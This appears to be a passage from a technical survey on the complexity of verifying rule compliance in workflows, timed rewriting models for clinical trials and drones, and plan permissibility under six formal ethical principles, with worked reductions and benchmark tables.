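Colombo Tosatto and colleagues proved that deciding partial compliance is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a compliant execution is a short certificate that the algorithm above can check. They proved that it is NP-hard by translating a standard NP-complete problem, the Hamiltonian path problem, into it. The Hamiltonian path problem asks whether some route through a network of one-way connections visits every node exactly once.

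Take four hospital stops, A, B, C and D, with one-way corridors from A to B, A to C, C to B and B to D. The translation has three steps:

1. Create a task for each stop and put the four tasks in one parallel block. Each execution then visits every stop once, in one of 24 orders.
2. Let each task make "the robot is at this stop" true and the same fact false for the other stops. Add a final task that makes all four facts false.
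3. For each ordered pair of different stops without a corridor, add a punctual obligation that forbids going directly from one to the other.

Of the 12 ordered pairs, 4 have corridors, so there are 8 obligations:

| After visiting | The next stop must not be |
|---|---|
| A | D |
| B | A or C |
| C | A or D |
| D | A, B or C |

The order A, B, C, D breaks the rule against going from B to C. The order A, C, B, D breaks no rule, because each move has a corridor and the final task satisfies the obligations triggered at D. The workflow is therefore partially compliant, and the compliant execution is the Hamiltonian path.

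Closing the corridor from C to B adds a ninth obligation. Neither C nor D then has a way out, so both would have to come last. None of the 24 orders complies, and the network has no Hamiltonian path.

The translation is fast because it needs only *n* + 1 tasks and fewer than *n*² obligations for *n* stops. Partial compliance is NP-complete, so the opposite question, whether a workflow has no compliant execution, is coNP-complete.

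### Full compliance and tautologies

Deciding full compliance is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because one violating execution is a short counterexample. The hardness proof translates the problem of deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology (true whatever the truth values of its propositions) into the problem of deciding full compliance.

For each proposition in φ, the workflow contains a choice between a task that makes it true and a task that makes it false. These choices are all in one parallel block, followed by a task called "test". This task triggers the only obligation, an achievement obligation that requires φ to be true by the end. Each execution produces one truth assignment, and every possible assignment occurs in some execution. The workflow is therefore fully compliant exactly when φ is a tautology.

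For instance, let φ be "the door is open or the robot waits". Two choices give four settings, and φ is false when the door is shut and the robot does not wait. An execution with that setting breaks the obligation, so the workflow is not fully compliant.

The hardness comes from letting the condition be an arbitrary formula. The proof needs only one obligation, and it would also work without parallel steps, because the choices could come one after another.

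### Which simpler variants are fast

The thesis showed that partial compliance is still NP-complete and full compliance is still coNP-complete when compensation is included. It also described simpler variants that limit the rule set to one obligation, keep obligations active from start to finish, or allow only single literals as triggers, deadlines and conditions. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021), a later paper with the same main title as the thesis, classifies the eight variants without compensation. The last row of the table covers four of them.

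| Obligations | Partial compliance | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| One, always active, single literals | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Several, always active, single literals | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| One, with trigger and deadline, single literals | Open | Polynomial |
| Several, with triggers and deadlines, single literals | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Any of the above, with formulas | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

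*Algorithms for tractable compliance problems* (Colombo Tosatto, Kelsen and colleagues, 2015) gives polynomial-time methods for one always-active obligation. This case is easy with single literals. For example, if the rule is that the robot must never sound its horn, a checker can delete every task that sounds the horn. The workflow is fully compliant if there is nothing to delete, and partially compliant if a complete execution remains after the deletion.

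With several obligations, partial compliance becomes hard even without parallel steps. Suppose the robot must visit every ward at some point, and at each of several junctions it chooses between two routes, each passing certain wards. Choosing routes that cover every ward amounts to solving SAT, where each junction represents a variable and each ward a clause.

Full compliance remains easy to check in this case because violating any one obligation refutes it, so a checker can test each obligation separately. Partial compliance, by contrast, requires a single execution that fulfils them all. The thesis had left open whether full compliance is coNP-complete for several conditional obligations made of single literals. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020) answered this with a polynomial-time method in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*.

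The method looks for a violation of each obligation, starting from each task that can trigger it. It represents the workflow as a tree of nested blocks and discards any choice that would skip the triggering task. It then works up the tree and labels each block by how it could contribute to a violation, for example by reaching the deadline without fulfilling the condition. The work for each block stays small because the number of possible labels is fixed and the method drops a label when a strictly better one is available.

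The method does not cover compensation, which makes full compliance hard to check again, even with single literals. An execution violates a chain only if it violates every obligation in it, so a checker cannot consider the obligations separately. In the ward example, suppose that after the last junction the robot must have left the first ward unvisited or, failing that, the second, and so on through all the wards. An execution violates this chain exactly when it has visited every ward, so deciding whether a violation is possible is as hard as SAT.

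### Checks in practice

In 2019, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues tested an earlier method for checking full compliance. This method also requires single literals and excludes compensation. It splits a workflow into versions without choices and compares the order of tasks in each version without listing the executions. The number of versions can grow exponentially with the number of choices, but parallel steps add little.

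The researchers tested the program on ten artificial workflows. The largest had about 10¹⁰⁷ executions but only 256 choice-free versions, and the program checked it in 132 milliseconds. Regorous, an existing tool that checks executions one by one, took 23 seconds for a workflow with 252 executions and 47 seconds for one with 63,504. The researchers stopped it after ten minutes on each of the other eight. But Regorous accepts more expressive rules, and the researchers acknowledge that real workflows are usually small enough for its approach.

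A guarantee of full compliance applies only while the robot follows the workflow and its tasks have their listed effects. If a message to the nurse fails to arrive, the robot may enter without having informed anyone, even though the check found no violation. The model also excludes a robot that retries until the message gets through, because it does not allow loops without a fixed limit.

Grohs and colleagues (2026) write that current compliance checking focuses on processes as they run. A monitor of this kind checks only one execution, so the hardness results don't apply to it. But it may detect a missed achievement obligation only at the deadline, when the robot is already in the ward.

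## Clinical-trial rules as a rewriting system

An agent that plans its own actions under rules with deadlines must search through its possible sequences of actions and keep track of time. In *A Rewriting Framework for Activities Subject to Regulations*, Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues (2012) studied this search for plans that comply with the rules. They applied their work to clinical trials, in which a drug's sponsor must collect conclusive data without endangering the subjects or violating the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They wanted software that could plan the work of clinical staff and raise an alarm when someone broke the rules.

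### Facts and rewrite rules

The model uses *multiset rewriting*. A state is a multiset of facts, meaning a collection in which the same fact can occur more than once, and a rule replaces some facts with others. Suppose the delivery robot is in a storeroom with two bags of blood. The state contains three facts:

{At(store), Bag(store), Bag(store)}

One rule describes loading a bag:

At(store), Bag(store) → At(store), Carrying

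The rule applies to any state that contains the facts on the left. It removes them, adds the facts on the right and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The new state is {At(store), Carrying, Bag(store)}, and the robot can use the rule again to load the second bag. With a variable *x* in place of "store", the same rule works for every room.

### Access rights that can leak

Computer security had already produced an undecidability theorem about systems of this kind. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman represented a computer's access rights as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Commands like "if Ann owns the file, let Bob read it" change the table, and some add new rows and columns. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether any sequence of commands could leak a right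 by giving it to a user who should not have it.

As Rothstein (2005) outlines in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, the proof uses the commands to simulate a Turing machine. Each tape cell becomes a user, and that user's rights over itself record the cell's symbol. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches a certain state, and no algorithm can predict in general whether it will.

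The problem becomes decidable if each command makes only one change to the table. A single new user can then stand in for all those that the commands might create, which limits the number of commands in the shortest leak. If commands can make several changes but cannot create users or objects, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, in *Computer Security*, reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year for which the problem can be solved in linear time.

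### Deadlines as critical states

The version of the FDA regulation that Kanovich and colleagues quote requires a sponsor to send a written report within 15 calendar days of learning of a serious and unexpected adverse experience with the drug. If an unexpected experience is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must also notify the FDA by telephone or fax within 7 days.

The model expresses such deadlines by attaching a timestamp to every fact. Dose(id1)@5 means that subject 1 received a dose on day 5, and Time@5 means that today is day 5. A clock action replaces Time@*T* with Time@(*T* + 1). All other actions are instantaneous. Their conditions can compare two timestamps, and the facts they create carry the current time or a later one.

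A *critical state* is one that matches a forbidden pattern. For the 7-day rule, the pattern is as follows, with the names of the facts slightly changed:

Time@*T*, Detected(subject, event)@*T*₁, Notified(subject, event, no)@*T*₂, where *T* > *T*₁ + 7

If staff detect a problem on day 10 and nobody notifies the FDA, the state becomes critical on day 18.

The paper's pattern for the 15-day rule instead matches a state that contains a detected problem and a report dated more than 15 days later. As printed, it catches a sponsor who reports late but not one who never reports. An engineer can avoid this gap by comparing the detection date with today's date, as the 7-day pattern does.

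In this model, an obligation with a deadline becomes a prohibition on states in which the deadline has passed and the duty is still outstanding. The model therefore cannot accommodate violations that an agent can make up for. A designer can make the delivery robot's unreported entry during quiet hours critical, but if the entry itself is also critical, no compliant plan reaches the report. When a ward needs urgent blood throughout quiet hours, no plan can comply with both the norm to enter and the norm to stay out.

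### Plans that branch

Some actions have several possible outcomes. A blood test replaces the fact "test scheduled" with either "positive" or "negative", and the result isn't known beforehand. A plan is therefore a tree that branches wherever an action has more than one outcome. If every action has one outcome, the tree is a single sequence. A plan is *compliant* if every branch leads from the initial state to a goal state and no state in the tree is critical.

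Goals can also include time constraints. One example in the paper requires staff to collect a subject's data 25 times at intervals of 28 days, with a tolerance of 5 days either way.

Unlike partial and full compliance for workflows, this definition separates what the planner chooses from what it cannot control. The planner needs only one suitable action at each point, but it must handle every outcome of that action.

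Under this definition, "keep calling until someone answers" is not a compliant plan if every phone call to the FDA might fail, because on one branch nobody ever answers. But a plan can comply even if it ends before a required report is made. If staff detect a life-threatening problem on day 10 and collect the last data on day 12, the plan can stop on day 12 and count as compliant although nobody has called the FDA, unless the goal also requires that no report is outstanding.

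### Why the number of facts matters

The complexity of finding a compliant plan depends on the form of the actions. An action is *balanced* if it creates as many facts as it removes, whatever the outcome.

| Actions | Does a compliant plan exist? |
|---|---|
| No restriction | Undecidable |
| Balanced, one outcome each | PSPACE-complete |
| Balanced, possibly several outcomes | EXPTIME-complete |

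Kanovich, Paul Rowe and Andre Scedrov proved the first result in 2009 for a version without time. Counter machines, which are simple computers with two counters, give a quick way to see why it holds. Their instructions add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether it is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that these machines can carry out any computation.

The number of copies of a fact A represents the first counter. Adding one creates a copy of A, and subtracting one removes a copy. A rewrite rule cannot test directly that A is absent, so the zero test uses an action that creates the fact Zero, and the designer makes any state that contains both Zero and A critical. A compliant plan can then use this action only when the counter is zero. If the goal is to reach the machine's final instruction, a compliant plan exists exactly when the machine halts.

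Balance prevents this by keeping the number of facts fixed at its initial value, *m*. If each fact contains at most *k* symbols, the state never needs more than *mk* symbols, excluding timestamps. Without this limit on size, a single fact could keep getting longer.

The rule for loading a bag of blood is balanced because it replaces one fact about the bag with another, but a rule that adds a log entry after each delivery is not. A designer can balance the second rule by starting with 100 blank entries and replacing one with a completed entry after each delivery, but the log is full after 100 deliveries.

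Actions may also create new identifiers, such as a number for each adverse event. The supply of identifiers is unlimited, but each state can contain only a limited number of them, so a search can reuse old ones. Kanovich and his co-authors need only 2*mk* identifiers.

### Truncated time differences

Even a balanced system can pass through infinitely many states, because the clock can keep advancing. To make the number of cases finite, Kanovich and colleagues record the gaps between timestamps instead of the timestamps. They also replace every gap longer than *D* with ∞, where *D* is the largest number in the rules, the goal and the initial state.

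Suppose *D* is 15, as in the reporting rules. Here are two states of a trial:

| Fact | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject received a dose | Day 3 | Day 100 |
| Staff detected a problem | Day 40 | Day 160 |
| Today | Day 45 | Day 165 |
| Next visit | Day 50 | Day 170 |

The gap between the dose and the problem is 37 days in the first state and 60 in the second. No rule can tell these gaps apart, because both exceed 15. The other gaps are the same, so both states have the representation

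⟨Dose, ∞, Problem, 5, Today, 5, Visit⟩

When the clock advances by a day, both states become ⟨Dose, ∞, Problem, 6, Today, 4, Visit⟩. The same actions apply in both and lead to states that again share a representation, so the planner can treat the two as one.

This would not work for dates far in the future. Visits 16 and 17 days away would both have the gap ∞, but a day later, at 15 and 16 days away, only the second would. This cannot happen in the model because an action can date a new fact at most *D* days ahead, and the designer makes *D* large enough to cover every date in the initial state.

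Each gap now has *D* + 2 possible values, namely 0 to *D* and ∞. Ten facts have nine gaps between them, so when *D* is 15 there are 17⁹, or about 119 billion, patterns. A counter that goes up to that number needs only 37 bits.

### Constraints that depend on the date

The method requires each time constraint to compare exactly two timestamps, so moving every date in the trial forward by a year does not change which actions are possible. Kanovich and his co-authors report that reachability becomes undecidable without this restriction. Their extended version, *A rewriting framework and logic for activities subject to regulations* (2015), also gives the model a semantics in linear logic and concludes that the restrictions on actions and time constraints are necessary for decidability.

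The size of a timestamp can serve as unlimited memory. A fact with timestamp 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ stores two counters, *a* and *b*. Suppose an action can replace this fact with a new one when today's date is exactly twice the old timestamp. The new timestamp is 2ᵃ⁺¹ × 3ᵇ, so the action has added one to *a*. An action that applies at 5/2 times the old timestamp subtracts one from *a*, and is possible only if the old timestamp is even. It also adds a factor of 5, which doesn't affect either counter. With similar conditions for changing *b* and for testing whether a counter is zero, a few facts can simulate a counter machine, even if every action is balanced.

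An ordinary calendar deadline does not cause this problem, because "finish by day 100" compares two timestamps if the initial state contains a fact Start@0 that no action changes. Expressing the deadline this way makes *D* larger.

### One outcome or several

When every action is balanced and has one outcome, the guess-and-count search used for planning without time also works here in polynomial memory, with representations instead of states. The only condition is that checking for critical states, goals and applicable actions must also take at most polynomial memory.

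The problem is PSPACE-hard because balanced actions can simulate a Turing machine with a fixed-length tape. One fact describes each cell, and each step of the machine replaces a few facts with the same number of new ones. The simulation does not use timestamps, so the deadlines do not put the problem in a higher complexity class than planning without time.

Several outcomes do. The planner now needs a continuation for each outcome, and those continuations can branch in turn. One way to decide whether a plan exists is to list all the representations and work backwards:

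1. Mark every goal state that is not critical.
2. Mark any other non-critical state in which some action has only marked outcomes.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.

A compliant plan exists exactly when this procedure marks the initial state. There can be exponentially many states, so the procedure takes exponential time. Kanovich and colleagues obtain the same bound using alternating Turing machines, whose steps can require either that some choice works or that every choice works. Balanced actions with several outcomes can in turn simulate these machines, so the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Therefore, no general planner for trials with uncertain test results can run in polynomial time.

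### A test with one hospital visit

Kanovich and his co-authors wrote their model in Maude, a language and tool for rewriting systems, and used its search command to look for compliant plans. The scenario was one subject's visit in a trial. Staff had to check vital signs and test the subject's blood and urine on the same day. The urine result could be normal, high or very high. A very high result required a second urine test within five days, and if the second result was high or very high, the subject needed a kidney test the same day.

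They tried two optimisations. The first treated plans that differ only in the order of their branches as the same plan. The second merged independent actions, such as the three initial tests, into one step, so that Maude did not have to explore every order of those actions. The table compares searches of the whole state space with neither optimisation and with both.

| Largest number in the rules (*D*) | Neither: states | Neither: seconds | Both: states | Both: seconds |
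|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63,000 | 91 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 166,000 | 263 | 3,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 373,000 | 603 | 6,000 | 5 |
| 6 | 755,000 | 1,651 | 13,000 | 13 |
| 8 | Unfinished after 40 minutes | – | 23,000 | 26 |

On average, the two optimisations together reduced the number of states by a factor of 58 and the search time by a factor of 118. Merging actions reduced the number of states by a factor of 23, and ignoring the order of branches reduced it by a factor of 8.

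The scenario has only one subject, one visit and four kinds of test. It omits the FDA reporting rules, whose 15-day deadline would require a *D* of at least 15. Even with both optimisations, the search time rose from 1 to 26 seconds as *D* went from 0 to 8. A trial with hundreds of subjects would need a planner that handles most of them separately. Monitoring avoids this search, since software only has to compare the critical-state patterns with the trial's current state.

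### Drones and points of no return

*Timed Multiset Rewriting and the Verification of Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems* (2016), by five of the same six authors, applies timed rewriting to drones. The drones must always have recent pictures of certain places, while wind pushes them off course and their batteries run down. They have no final goal, so a good run continues forever without any picture becoming too old.

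Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues (2021) extended this work in *On the Complexity of Verification of Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems*. In one of their examples, a drone with 7 units of energy is at position (5, 6) at time 5, and the last picture of that position dates from time 0. Taking a picture changes the picture's timestamp to 5, reduces the drone's energy to 6 and sets the timestamp of the fact about the drone to 6, so the drone cannot act again until the clock reaches 6.

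Systems in which every action uses up time in this way are called *progressing*. Their actions are balanced, create at least one fact dated in the future and never remove a future fact. With *m* facts, fewer than *m* actions can take place between two clock ticks, so no run can have infinitely many actions in one moment.

The 2021 report compares four properties:

- *Realizability*: at least one good run exists.
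- *Survivability*: every possible run is good, whatever the drones and the wind do.
- *Recoverability*: no run that has complied so far can reach a point of no return, such as a place too far from base for the remaining charge.
- *Reliability*: after any run that has complied so far, the drones can still continue with a good one.

For progressing systems, recoverability and reliability are equivalent. Survivability implies both, and both imply realizability. The supervised Pac-Man lacked recoverability in dead ends, and the delivery robot lacks it if it may set out just before quiet hours.

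Verifying any of the four properties is PSPACE-complete for progressing systems. Restricting the question to a fixed period makes the problems easier, unless the polynomial hierarchy equals PSPACE. Over a fixed period, realizability is NP-complete, and reliability is in Π₂ᴾ, at the second level of the hierarchy. Survivability is in Pᴺᴾ and is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

The clinical-trial model counts time in whole days. *Compliance in Real Time Multiset Rewriting Models* (2018) adapts compliance to dense time, where events can happen at any real-valued moment. Finding a run that avoids critical states is still PSPACE-complete for balanced systems.

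### Plans that survive disruption

Branching actions cover outcomes that the planner knows about when it chooses an action, but a flight delay or a change to the task can come at any point. In *Technical Report: Time-Bounded Resilience*, Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024) ask whether a plan can withstand a given number of such disruptions. In their example, a researcher must fly from Frankfurt to Dubrovnik in time for the main event of a conference. Disruptions can delay a flight by 30 minutes or move the event by an hour.

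A plan is resilient to one disruption if it reaches the goal on time when nothing goes wrong and if, after any single disruption, some new plan still reaches the goal on time. Disruptions can occur only during the first *a* units of time, and the traveller then has *b* more units to recover. To be resilient to two disruptions, a plan must allow a new plan after the first disruption that is itself resilient to one more.

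With no disruptions, the problem is NP-complete, because a plan is a short certificate. With one disruption, it is at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, because the question becomes whether there is a plan such that every disruption can be met with a new plan. Each further disruption adds two levels. These results apply to progressing systems with fixed time limits and simple critical patterns. Deciding an earlier version of resilience, which has no time limits, is PSPACE-complete for balanced systems.

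The condition on critical patterns matters even for a plan check. Suppose a hospital's rules make a state critical if it contains *k* patients, every two of whom have shared a room. For a fixed small *k*, a program can try every group. But if *k* can grow with the rule set, finding such a group is the clique problem, which is NP-complete. Ban Kirigin and colleagues prove that checking whether a given run avoids all critical states is coNP-complete in general, but takes polynomial time if the number of variables in each pattern has a fixed limit. The earlier result that realizability within a fixed period is in NP relied on such checks being fast. The 2024 report also describes an error in the 2016 proof that this problem is NP-hard and gives a new proof, which covers the case of no disruptions.

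## Checking plans against six ethical principles

The clinical-trial model forbids certain states, no matter who or what brings them about. Many ethical principles also depend on whether the agent caused a harm, used it to reach its goal or could have prevented it. To apply such a principle, a checker has to compare a plan with what would have happened otherwise. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) wrote six principles as exact tests for plans and worked out how much computation each needs.

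The checks cover whole plans because judging each action separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose a robot must wake a patient to give a drug that will end the patient's pain. Waking the patient briefly makes things worse, so a utilitarian controller that considered only that step would forbid it, and the patient would never get the drug.

### Variables, actions, events and utilities

In their planning model, each variable has a finite set of values. A *fact* gives one variable a value, such as "lever = left", and a state gives every variable a value. An action has a precondition and a list of effects, and an effect can have its own condition ("if the lever is on the left, it moves to the right"). The agent can always choose the empty action ε, which changes nothing. A task also specifies an initial state and the facts that make up the goal.

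Outside events have the same form as actions, but they happen at fixed times that the agent doesn't control. At each step the agent acts first, then any event due at that step happens. Lindner and his co-authors add empty actions to the end of a short plan so that its final state comes after the last event. The engineer must know all the events in advance, so the model does not cover dilemmas whose outcome depends on what another program will do.

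A utility function *u* assigns a number to each action and each fact. A negative number means morally bad, zero means neutral and a positive number means good. The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of its facts. An action's utility is independent of the utilities of its effects, so an engineer can mark lying as bad even when a lie does no damage.

To find out what would have happened if the agent had skipped a step, a checker replaces that step with ε and simulates the plan again. If a later action has become impossible, the simulation skips it too.

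### Two trolley problems

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the principles with two well-known dilemmas. In the first, a runaway tram is about to kill five men, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a footbridge into the tram's path.

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | One man and five men (alive or dead), tram (start, left or right), lever (left or right) | Big man (on the bridge or dead on the track), five men (alive or dead) |
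| Agent's action | Pull: the lever changes sides | Push: the big man is dead on the track |
| Utility of the action | 0 | −1 |
| Outside event | At time 1, the tram takes the track that the lever selects. At time 2, it kills whoever is there | At time 1, the tram kills the five if the big man is still on the bridge |
| Initial state | Everyone alive, tram at the start, lever on the right (towards the five) | Big man on the bridge, five alive |
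| Goal | Five alive | Five alive |

In both dilemmas, the one man contributes 1 to the total if he lives and −1 if he dies, and the five together contribute 5 or −5. The final state is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4 after acting and 1 − 5 = −4 after doing nothing. Many people judge pushing very differently from pulling, but since the totals are the same, a principle that separates them must depend on more than the final total.

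### The six tests

Let π be a plan and *s* its final state, and call a fact with negative utility a *harm*. The plan is permissible under each principle if it meets the following condition:

- *Deontology*: every action *a* in π has *u*(*a*) ≥ 0.
- *Utilitarianism*: *u*(*s*) ≥ *u*(*s*′) for every final state *s*′ that the agent could have reached.
- *Do-no-harm*: every harm in *s* would still be there at the end if the agent had skipped any subset of the actions in π.
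- *The Asimovian principle*: every harm in *s* would still be there at the end of every alternative plan.
- *Do-no-instrumental-harm*: no harm in *s* is a means to a goal.
- *Double effect*: π satisfies both deontology and do-no-instrumental-harm, at least one goal fact is good, no goal fact is bad, and *u*(*s*) > 0.

The table shows the verdicts and the complexity of checking a plan.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing (in either dilemma) | Complexity of the check |
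|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Polynomial |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible | coNP-complete |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | coNP-complete |
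| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | coNP-complete |

The Asimovian principle formalises the whole of Asimov's first law, including its second half, which forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction. A plan fails if it leads to any harm that another plan would have avoided, even if the other plan would have been worse. The bystander therefore has no permissible plan, because one man dies avoidably if he pulls the lever and five die avoidably if he does not. Every plan that satisfies this principle also satisfies do-no-harm, because the alternatives to a plan include shortened versions of it.

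Do-no-harm compares a plan with all its shortened versions, including doing nothing. Suppose a ward is dangerously cold, and a robot turns the heating on and then off again. The ward ends up as cold as it was at the start, so the plan does no harm compared with doing nothing. But if the robot had skipped only the second action, the ward would be warm, so the plan is impermissible. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed an earlier version of do-no-harm in 1994 that accepts any harm already present at the start.

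Under double effect, pushing the man is impermissible because the push is bad in itself and because his death is a means to saving the five. A controller can give both reasons when it explains its refusal. Read literally, however, the definition also rules out doing nothing on the footbridge, where the final total is −4. This leaves no permissible option, whereas people who appeal to double effect usually conclude that the bystander should not push.

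The tests for harm check only the final state, so they permit a robot to knock a patient over if it then helps the patient up unhurt. Engineers can prevent this by adding a fact such as "the patient has fallen", which stays true once it becomes true. Grandi and colleagues do not need such facts, because they express values in temporal logic, which can describe every moment of a plan.

### When a harm is a means

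A harm is a means to a goal fact if the goal fact holds at the end of the plan but would not if the harm were deleted from the effects of some of the actions. In the footbridge case, deleting "the big man is dead on the track" from the effects of the push leaves him on the bridge, and the tram kills the five, so his death is a means. In the switch case, the five survive even if the tram does not kill the man on the side track, so his death is a side effect.

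Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord proposed a simpler definition in 2017. It counts one effect as a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first and a later action produces the second. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018) give a counterexample in the workshop version of their paper. A robot announces tea, serves Bob and then serves Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets her tea later, so the simpler definition counts Bob's wanting tea as a means to Alice's getting it. The counterfactual definition avoids this mistake because Alice would still have been served if the announcement had not made Bob want tea.

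A checker may have to delete an effect from several actions at once. If a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, deleting one source leaves the room lit, so the checker must delete both to show that light was needed to see an object. Deleting every occurrence can also mislead. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light's final state unchanged, while deleting only one changes it. The definition therefore covers every subset of occurrences.

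A plan can satisfy do-no-harm and still fail do-no-instrumental-harm. Suppose an action makes *p* and a harm *h* true. An outside event then achieves the goal if *p* and *h* have the same truth value, and makes *h* true in any case. Skipping the action does not prevent the harm, so the plan satisfies do-no-harm. But deleting *h* alone from the action's effects would leave *p* true and *h* false when the event happens, and the goal would fail. The harm is therefore a means to the goal, which do-no-instrumental-harm forbids.

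The verdict on pushing also depends on how an engineer represents the big man's death. The model uses one variable for both his death and his position on the track. With separate variables, the tram would stop because he is on the track, whether or not he is dead. Deleting his death would then not endanger the five, so the death would count as a side effect, and pushing would satisfy do-no-instrumental-harm. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Double effect would still forbid the push, but only because the engineer gave the action a utility of −1.

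### Where the computation goes

Checking deontology takes one pass through the plan to look for an action with negative utility.

If a plan violates the do-no-harm principle, the violation has a short certificate consisting of a harm and a set of actions whose omission would have prevented it. One simulation is enough to check the certificate, so deciding whether a plan satisfies the principle is in coNP. Finding such a set can take much longer. A 30-step plan has 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) subsets of actions that the agent could have skipped, and trying them all at a million simulations per second would take about 18 minutes.

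Do-no-instrumental-harm has the same worst-case complexity, but the number of simulations depends on how many actions can produce a given harm. If *k* actions can produce it, there are 2ᵏ − 1 ways to delete the harm from the effects of at least one action. If only one action can produce it, one extra simulation is enough, however long the plan is. The other conditions of double effect take polynomial time to check, so the complexity of double effect comes entirely from this test.

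To check a plan against utilitarianism or the Asimovian principle, the checker must consider everything the agent could have done instead, not just versions of the plan with some actions skipped. The only alternative that avoids a harm may be exponentially long. Under the Asimovian principle, for example, a robot may stand idle beside a patient in pain only if no sequence of its actions would relieve the pain. To test this, the checker runs a planner once for each harm in the final state, with the absence of that harm as the goal. Planning takes polynomial memory, so the check does too.

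The check is also as hard as planning. Any planning problem with one goal fact that is false at the start can be turned into a permissibility check by counting the absence of that fact as a harm. Doing nothing is then permissible exactly when no plan reaches the goal.

The proof for utilitarianism adds two actions to an arbitrary planning problem, each worth one point. The first is always available, while the second is available only once the original goal holds. A plan consisting of only the first action is permissible exactly when the original goal cannot be reached, because otherwise the agent could have earned two points.

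If designers consider only alternatives no longer than, say, the given plan, both problems are in coNP, because any better alternative is then a short counterexample. The robot beside the patient would have to rule out only short plans for relieving the pain.

### A formula written as a plan

To show that checking do-no-harm is coNP-hard, Lindner and his co-authors use 3SAT. This is the version of SAT where the formula is a list of clauses, all of which must be true, and each clause joins three propositions or negated propositions with "or". It is also NP-complete. Take a formula with two clauses:

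(*x* ∨ *y* ∨ *z*) ∧ (¬*x* ∨ ¬*y* ∨ ¬*z*)

It is true whenever *x*, *y* and *z* do not all have the same value. In the corresponding planning task, all facts start out false, and the plan has seven actions:

1. X, Y and Z make *x*, *y* and *z* true.
2. C₁ makes *c*₁ true if the first clause is true, and C₂ makes *c*₂ true if the second clause is true.
3. G makes the goal *g* true. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both true, it also makes *b* true.
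4. B makes *b* false.

The only harm is that *b* is false. The full plan ends with this harm, and the question is whether skipping some actions would prevent it.

| Actions skipped | True propositions | Both clauses true? | *b* after G | *b* at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *x*, *y*, *z* | No | False | False (harm) |
| B | *x*, *y*, *z* | No | False | False (harm) |
| Z | *x*, *y* | Yes | True | False (harm) |
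| Z and B | *x*, *y* | Yes | True | True (no harm) |

Skipping Z and B prevents the harm, so the plan is impermissible. Choosing which of X, Y and Z to skip amounts to choosing a truth assignment, and the harm is avoidable exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. If the two clauses were instead "*x*" and "¬*x*", each written three times to fill its clause, no assignment would make both true, so the harm would be unavoidable and the plan permissible.

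The 2018 and 2019 versions of the paper contain a misprint in this proof. In both, G makes *b* false when the clauses are true. Since *b* starts out false, no action could then make it true, and the plan would be permissible for every formula. The proof works if G makes *b* true, as it does here. The last line of the proof also has impermissibility as coNP-hard where it should be NP-hard.

### Searching for a plan that does no harm

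In *Moral Planning*, a student project that Lindner and Mattmüller supervised, Benninger (2018) tested programs that construct do-no-harm plans. The test problems come from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat, which dies if the player walks or pushes a crate onto its square, and a train, which crashes if a crate is on the tracks when it passes.

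The table compares an ordinary planner that ignores harm with three planners that look for permissible plans. All three check that a plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle before accepting it. The first does only this check, while the second also steers the search away from states that contain any harm. The third instead steers the search away from avoidable harm only, which it identifies by examining the subsets of each partial plan. Times are in seconds, and all runs used the same search heuristic.

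| Problem | Steps: ordinary / permissible plan | Ordinary planner | Check only | Steer away from any harm | Steer away from avoidable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 / 10 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 7 / 9 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 5 / 22 | 0.003 | 0.629 | 0.213 | Over 3,600 |
| 4 | 5 / 22 | 0.003 | 809 | 775 | Over 3,600 |

Problem 4 is the same as problem 3 except that a train crashes at the first time step whatever the player does. In problem 3, the permissible plan ends without harm, so the planner has nothing to compare. In problem 4, the planner has to confirm that the player could not have prevented the crash, and a 22-step plan has 2²² = 4,194,304 subsets. The search therefore takes about 13 minutes instead of less than a second.

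Bad plans are much quicker to reject than permissible plans are to approve. The check-only planner considered 5,619 candidate plans for problem 4 and rejected nearly all of them almost at once, because it first tries doing nothing, which already saves the cat. The check is slowest when a harm is outside the robot's control and the plan is permissible.

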